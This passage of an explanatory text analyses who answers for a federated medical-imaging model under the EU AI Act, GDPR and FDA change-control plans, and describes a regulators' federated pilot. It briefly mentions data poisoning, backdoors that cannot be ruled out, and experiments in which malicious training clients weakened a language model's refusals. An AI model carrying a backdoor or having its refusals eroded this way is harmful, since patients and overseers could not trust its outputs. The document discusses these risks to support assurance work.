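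The whole case may be weak even if each line looks strong. If each of the six claims has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 30%. Claims can also undermine one another. Kotevska and colleagues give an example in which three privacy protections each work as intended, but an observer can combine the timing of rounds, the public list of members and the released model to infer when a hospital took part. Here, the stored updates help the hospitals trace faults but weaken any promise to keep scans private. If the hospitals switched to secure aggregation to keep that promise, the developers would have to replace all the evidence that depends on individual updates.

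The table also shows an assessor what to reassess when something changes. If hospital 7 buys a new scanner, its old test results no longer support the accuracy claim, and it should test the model on new scans before relying on it again. The records of the first 200 rounds are unaffected. If the hospital then trains on images from the new scanner, it needs a new dataset root and another check of its labels, and the federation will have a new model to assess.

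## Who must answer for a federated model under current law

Somebody has to sign the ten hospitals' assurance case and take responsibility if it is wrong. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 puts most of the duties for a high-risk system on a single *provider*, roughly the party that develops the system and releases it under its own name. *Deployers*, the organisations that use the system in their work, have fewer duties. This division suits a company that holds its own training data, but the provider of a federated model may have to answer for scans it is not allowed to see.

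### When the duties begin

A model that reads scans will normally count as high-risk, because it is a medical device that an independent body has to assess. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postpones the main duties to 2 August 2028 for such products and to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification. Bürgler, in *Federated Learning*, places healthcare under Annex III, but the medical device rules come under Annex I, so the later date should apply to the ten hospitals. The medical device rules are already in force.

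The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' notice *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The postponement covers Articles 10 to 15, which set requirements for the system, and Article 25, which divides responsibility along the supply chain. Article 43, on conformity assessment, is not itself postponed, but the provider's duty to have the assessment done is, so in practice assessment is postponed to the same date.

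A system already on the market by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly. If the hospitals release version 200 in 2027, they can keep supplying it after August 2028 without an assessment under the Act. It is unclear whether another training round, which changes the parameters but not the architecture, would end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could affect public hospitals.

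The European Commission may also narrow the duties before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where product laws, such as the medical device rules, already protect people at least as well as the Act. It can then limit the overlapping duties.

### Who counts as the provider

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. Woisetschläger, Mertel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union* that the server's operator controls the model while the clients control the data, so at first sight both are providers. The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, lets organisations be *joint controllers* of personal data and divide the duties between them, but the AI Act has no equivalent "joint providership".

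Woisetschläger and colleagues resolve this by reading the Act according to its purpose. The Act is meant to ensure that somebody designs the whole system to be safe, so they treat only the server's operator as the provider. This gives the authorities one party to deal with, and it suits a company like Google, which runs its own server and ships the model. It is less convincing when hospitals hire a firm only to run the computers, because the Act's definition of a provider refers to the name on the product, which would not be the firm's.

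| Arrangement | Likely provider | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A company recruits the hospitals, runs the server and sells the model | The company | It never sees the scans |
| The hospitals' association releases the model and hires a firm to run the server | The association | It depends on the firm for the updates and on the hospitals for the scans |
| Each hospital puts the model into service for its own use, under its own name | Each hospital, for its own copy | Each one needs evidence from the other nine |

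Courts have not had to choose between these readings because the duties do not apply yet. The hospitals can avoid most of the uncertainty by setting up a company that both runs the server and releases the model under its own name. That company is then the provider under either reading.

### What the contracts have to cover

The company needs contracts with the hospitals because it will be responsible for work it can't do itself. Woisetschläger and colleagues propose general terms that bind both the server's operator and the clients, and oblige the clients to report what the Act requires.

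The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service, component or process for it. Under Article 25(4), the agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) puts the maximum fine for breaches of the high-risk rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue.

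Article 25(4) does not list training data, so a hospital might argue that the duty does not cover it. But a hospital that trains a local model and sends back the changes is arguably supplying a component or a service. The company needs the agreement anyway, so signing one that meets Article 25(4) is the cautious course. Developers who publish free and open-source tools are exempt, so the company can't demand such an agreement from the makers of an open-source training program.

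The contract with the ten hospitals should at least settle who may inspect the scans, how long each hospital keeps them, which changes it must announce and what happens when it leaves. It should also require each hospital to confirm its legal basis for using patients' data. Bürgler notes that the provider's declaration of conformity must affirm GDPR compliance, so the company will be signing a statement about data processing that took place at the hospitals.

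A contract does not transfer the provider's duties. If hospital 6 mislabels its archive and the authorities fine the company, the company has to pay and then try to recover the money from hospital 6. To do so, it must prove that hospital 6 caused the fault. This may be impossible if secure aggregation hid the updates and nobody kept them, in which case the company bears the loss.

Strict terms can change who is responsible under data protection law. A *controller* decides why and how personal data is processed, while a *processor* acts on the controller's instructions. Woisetschläger and colleagues warn that a server operator who gives clients detailed orders about training and data could become the controller, with the clients as processors. The operator could then be answerable under the GDPR for scans it never receives.

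When a model is trained on phones, responsibility cannot realistically be shared. Woisetschläger and colleagues conclude that the server's operator must carry all of it and should isolate the training program on each phone as far as possible. They expect that hospitals could take on some of the responsibility, because hospitals already keep careful records for other reasons.

### The duties one by one

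Suppose the hospitals' company is the provider and runs the server. The table shows who could supply the evidence for each duty.

| Duty | The company can show | Only the hospitals can show | Nobody can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | Labelling rules and the results of its indirect checks | The scans, their origin and who labelled them | That all 10,000 labels are correct |
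| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Design, code, settings and combined test results | A description of each dataset and the local test reports | The contents of an update that everyone has deleted |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | That the released software records its own use | The records of its use on their patients | What happened in use that the software did not log |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Defences, attack exercises and tests on public scans | Accuracy on their own patients | That the model has no backdoor |
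| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Which changes it planned and how the versions differ | Whether their scanners, staff or labelling changed | How the model will behave after future rounds |

Article 10 requires training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. "To the best extent possible" leaves room for indirect checks when nothing better is available. A company probably could not rely on that wording if it used label counts when it could have sent an expert to ten hospitals. A provider that trains on millions of phones has a much better argument, since it has no practical way to inspect the data on them.

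The provider must also look for harmful bias, which can require sensitive information such as patients' ethnicity. A new Article 4a permits this use only if other data isn't good enough, no other party receives or can access the sensitive data, and whoever uses the data deletes it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The ban on access by others suits a federation well, because each hospital can compare the model's errors between groups and send only the counts. But deletion prevents a later assessor from repeating the comparison, so each hospital should keep the counts and a fingerprint of the program that produced them.

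Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation that includes where the training data came from, how people labelled it and how the model performed in testing. The company can write the parts about the server and the model, but it needs ten separate descriptions of the data. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the assessing body must accept. A company owned by public hospitals might not qualify, because the European definition of a small company generally excludes firms in which public bodies control 25% or more.

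Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically while people are using it, but it does not require a log of the training. The Article 12 log might show that version 200 processed a certain scan on a certain day and found no tumour. If that result was wrong, the company would need the training record and the stored updates to trace the mistake to a hospital. Articles 10 and 11 require parts of that evidence, but no article requires the company to keep every update.

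Under Article 15, the provider must declare the system's accuracy and take appropriate measures against attacks, including data poisoning and attacks that extract confidential information. It doesn't have to prove that no backdoor exists, which would be impossible. The hospitals' written decision on whether to hide the updates belongs in the technical documentation, because it favours protection against one of these attacks over the other.

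Monitoring accuracy during training also takes time. Bürgler describes three options: testing only at the end, testing every few rounds, or starting the next round while the test is still running. Testing only at the end could waste the whole run if the model is useless, and Bürgler considers it incompatible with the Act's quality-management rules. For ten hospitals, testing every few rounds is a sensible compromise. If encryption prevents the server from testing the model, the hospitals must test it, but the provider remains responsible for the result.

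For a medical device, the *conformity assessment* under Article 43 is part of the assessment that the device rules already require. A *notified body*, an independent organisation approved by a national authority, normally carries it out. As adopted in 2024, the Act entitles a notified body to full access to the training, validation and test data where it needs this for its work, including remotely. The company can't grant access to scans it doesn't hold, so every hospital has to agree to access in advance. If one refuses, the notified body can't examine a tenth of the training data.

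The company should also check that its notified body will still be entitled to assess high-risk AI. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, bodies that already assess medical devices may do so under certain conditions for 18 months after the amendments took effect. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for medical devices begin, so a body that wants to continue will need a separate designation under the Act.

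### When further training needs a new assessment

A certified system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. Endal and colleagues explain this as a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects either compliance with the high-risk requirements or the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider planned, described in the technical documentation and had assessed at the start.

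The hospitals could use this exception for round 201. Their plan might allow up to 20 more rounds with the same hospitals, the same training program and scanners from a fixed list, and require agreed tests before each release. If hospital 7 trained on images from a scanner not on the list, the change would fall outside the plan. The company would have to show that the change did not affect compliance, or apply for a new assessment.

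A hospital can also become a provider without intending to. Under Article 25, anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes over the provider's role. If the children's hospital fine-tunes version 200 on its own scans, it may become the provider of the resulting model. The original company would then no longer be the provider of that version, but under the Omnibus it would have to supply documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give technical access for testing. It could not supply the other nine hospitals' scans because it never had them.

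Different rules apply if the hospitals fine-tune a *general-purpose model*, which can do many kinds of task, such as a large language model. Endal and colleagues report that the Commission's guidelines presume that whoever modifies such a model is its provider if the modification uses at least a third of the computing power used in the original training. Suppose the original developer trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, and each of the ten hospitals adds 1,000 letters of 500 tokens. Together they would add 5 million tokens, or one part in 400,000, which would leave them far below the threshold.

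Endal and colleagues criticise this measure because a change that needs little computation can greatly alter a model's behaviour. The experiments in which malicious clients weakened a language model's refusals support that criticism. The threshold is only indicative, and staying below it does not exempt a medical product containing the language model from the high-risk rules.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

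The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement called a *predetermined change control plan*. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance or approval for a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the manufacturer to submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

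The FDA's guidance for AI devices divides the plan into three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers data management, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls those risks. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use.

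This works reasonably well for a federation with fixed members. The ten hospitals could describe additional rounds, commit to testing every version at every site and set the scores each version must reach. They should choose those scores carefully, because a good model with a 5% chance of failing at each hospital through bad luck will fail at one or more of the ten about 40% of the time. Larger test sets would reduce these false alarms. A lower pass mark would too, but it would also let worse models through.

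Changes in membership are harder to plan for. The plan could set entry conditions for an eleventh hospital, such as approved scanners, an independent check of 100 labels and a successful test run of the training program. A hospital that meets them would be a foreseeable addition, even though nobody could name it in advance. But if the hospital treats children and the device is authorised only for adults, training on its scans would not extend the authorisation to children. The manufacturer would need a new submission before offering the model for use in children.

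A hospital's departure can also take the federation outside its plan. If the only hospital with scans of a rare implant leaves, later training rounds may gradually erase what the model learned from those scans, and no remaining hospital will have the scans needed to detect the loss. The plan should set a minimum number of hospitals for each important patient group and stop releases when the number falls below it. If the departing hospital also demands that its influence be removed, the company has to retrain the model, and the plan should treat this as a separate kind of change with its own tests.

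### Whether federated learning makes compliance easier

Researchers disagree about whether the AI Act favours federated learning. Woisetschläger, Erben and colleagues (2024) argue in *Federated Learning Priorities Under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act could bring the method into mainstream use. They give two main reasons, based on a January 2024 draft of the Act. Data is easier to trace and protect when it stays where it is, and organisations that would never export their records may be willing to join, which gives the model broader and less biased examples.

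Bürgler agrees about the benefits for data protection and adds that the final Act recommends technology that brings algorithms to the data. But Bürgler argues that lawmakers wrote the Act's duties on data governance, robustness and quality management mainly with centralised training in mind. Unless the authorities interpret those duties flexibly, federated learning may need its own rules.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Woisetschläger and colleagues acknowledge that a federated system can't easily satisfy Article 10, because its training data is inaccessible by design, and they leave open whether indirect checks will be enough. Bürgler takes much of the technical analysis from their paper, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

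Federation can help a model meet the requirement for representative data, for example by including a children's hospital that could not have shared its scans. However, it also makes it harder to prove that the data is representative and correctly labelled. Keeping scans in one place makes it easy to say where they are, but an assessor also needs to know whether each scan's diagnosis is right.

Bürgler suggests agnostic federated learning, which trains for the worst-off clients, as one way to approach Article 10, but notes that it does not correct bias in the data. This is a serious limitation because Article 10 imposes a duty about data quality.

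A separate legal framework seems unnecessary for ten hospitals. Inspections and contracts can supply most of what the existing duties require, though a few outsiders would need access to some scans. Bürgler's case for one is stronger for phones, because interpreting the existing duties flexibly would mean accepting indirect evidence for almost everything.

### Regulators as clients

Some regulators have tried federated learning themselves. *Federated learning* (Horst, Loustalot and colleagues) describes a joint project of Swissmedic (the Swiss medicines and devices agency), the FDA and the Danish Medicines Agency. The project concerns TRICIA, a Swissmedic tool that reads reports of serious incidents with medical devices and helps staff decide which to handle first. Swissmedic received about 5,500 such reports in 2023. Other agencies were interested in the tool, but Swissmedic had trained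 it on Swiss reports, and the agencies could not simply pool their confidential files.

At a conference in 2024, the three agencies tested a federated version with five clients. Each client held 500 fictional reports that a language model had written about one type of device. After three rounds, the shared model rated the severity of incidents correctly 49.01% of the time, compared with 41.31% for the best model that a client had trained alone.

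This is weak evidence that federation improves accuracy. The reports were artificial. If the test set had 100 reports, like the project's validation set, each score would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Horst and colleagues call the performance modest and say their main aim was to show that a shared model could improve on isolated ones. The existing Swiss tool, trained on real reports, reaches 81.44% for severity.

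The project is more informative about the practical difficulties. The agencies' reports may differ in length and vocabulary, and one agency may want to predict how badly a patient was harmed while another wants to know how likely the incident is to recur. The agencies also have to agree on how often to update the model and who decides, as the ten hospitals must before they write a change plan.

Horst and colleagues also worry that an agency could repeatedly skip training and still receive the improved model. They say the partners have to trust one another because no one can track exactly who takes part in each round. That seems too pessimistic for a few known institutions, since a server can authenticate each client and sign a list of participants after every round. The partners would still have to trust one another to train on sound data, which is harder to verify.

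The test does not show how any of the three agencies would judge a federated medical device. TRICIA supports the regulators' own work, and the paper carries a disclaimer that its views may not reflect the FDA's. But the test did give some regulators' staff practical experience of working without being able to see their partners' data.

### Standards still to come

Late standards were one of the main reasons for postponing the AI Act's duties. If a provider follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the European Union has officially recognised for this purpose, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Without one, the provider has to justify its own methods.

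The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and product laws together. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the Act's risk and quality management requirements with those in product laws. Its guidance on monitoring systems after release is due by 2 September 2027. These documents could make the hospitals' work easier, but only if they address data that no single party can inspect.

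The new rules for approving notified bodies classify AI systems by the applicable product law and by technology, with separate codes for systems that process images, text or sound, for instance. None of the codes mentions distributed training, so a notified body could qualify to assess image-reading medical devices without having shown that it can assess a federation. The company should ask about the body's experience with federated learning before applying.

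The most specific official guidance discussed so far is the European Union's 2025 report on federated learning, which concerns data protection. It stresses that keeping data local does not exempt a provider from data protection law, and that developers must assess case by case whether the updates and the finished model contain personal data. Following the report does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Until a harmonised standard covers federated training, the company will have to persuade its notified body that site visits, signed records and local test results can adequately replace inspecting one pooled dataset.
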